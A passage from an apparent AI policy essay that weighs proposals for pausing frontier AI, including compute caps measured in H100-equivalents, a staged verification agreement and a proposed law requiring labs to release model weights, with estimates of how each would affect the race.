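The cap also measures only speed, though memory matters for running agents. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 48 H100s to run comfortably, three times the cap. Nvidia's H20 has more memory than an H100 but less than a sixth of its speed. Forty H20s would hold the model but count as only six H100-equivalents, so their owner could run agents slowly without having to declare them.

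Scher and colleagues focused on stopping new training, at a time when AI models did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. They say that once an existing model can automate much of AI development, governments must use more invasive measures to control how people run it. Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, and Kimi K3 can improve training methods on its own for days. By their reasoning, the agreement would now also need rules for running models, which the draft does not work out.

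These measures would burden almost everyone who works with AI. Universities would have to move modest clusters into monitored buildings, researchers would have to leave their field or accept supervision, and the public would wait longer for the benefits of better models. In the United States, the research bans would also face a constitutional challenge. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works.

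Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet want such an agreement, and propose building up to it in stages. IFP, which thinks AI should not be slowed without good reason, supports some possible early steps: a data centre that outsiders can fully verify, prizes for better verification technology, and talks with China on joint guidelines. Without these steps, neither the US nor China could trust the other to keep a wider agreement, though the steps themselves would not limit displacement.

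### Require labs to release their models

Gold (2026), a software engineer, asks Amodei in *An open letter to Dario* to support a law requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public. Anthropic would have to publish Claude Fable's weights on the day it released the model, and OpenAI would have to do the same with Astra. Models that a company used only internally would be exempt. Gold argues that the big labs will help write any other rule and then use it to protect themselves, because they can afford the lawyers and their challengers can't.

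Such a law could slow the race by making it less profitable to lead. If any cloud company could sell access to a lab's newest model, the lab would earn much less from it and have less money for the next one. Gan's finding that labs would slow down if they published every discovery immediately is a related reason to expect this effect. In Gan's model, labs that no longer compete for a prize but still keep their research separate put 0.33% of their computing power into capabilities research and face a 12% chance of catastrophe. Full publication lowers that chance to 6%.

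Gold's law would not meet the conditions for that result. Weights let people use a model but don't show them how to build its successor, which is what the findings in Gan's model are about. The law's exemption for internal models also gives labs an obvious way round it, although Gold writes that there is "nothing in it to game or dodge". A lab could stop selling its best model, use it for research and release something weaker. Labs would then still have an incentive to race in private, and the public would know less about what they had.

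Compulsory release of model weights would also add to displacement if the pause bound only frontier labs. Suppose an outside developer is three months behind the labs and moves at 40% of their former pace. Without the weights, it would spend the first 7.5 months of a two-year pause catching up, then advance the frontier by 6.6 months' worth of progress at the labs' old rate. With the weights, it would start level and advance the frontier by 9.6 months' worth. A group moving at 7% of the labs' former pace would not catch up within two years without the weights, but with them it could improve on the world's best model from the first day.

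The release would also let Chinese companies download American models that they can now only approximate through distillation, which means training on the models' answers. American law could not require those companies to publish what they built next in return.
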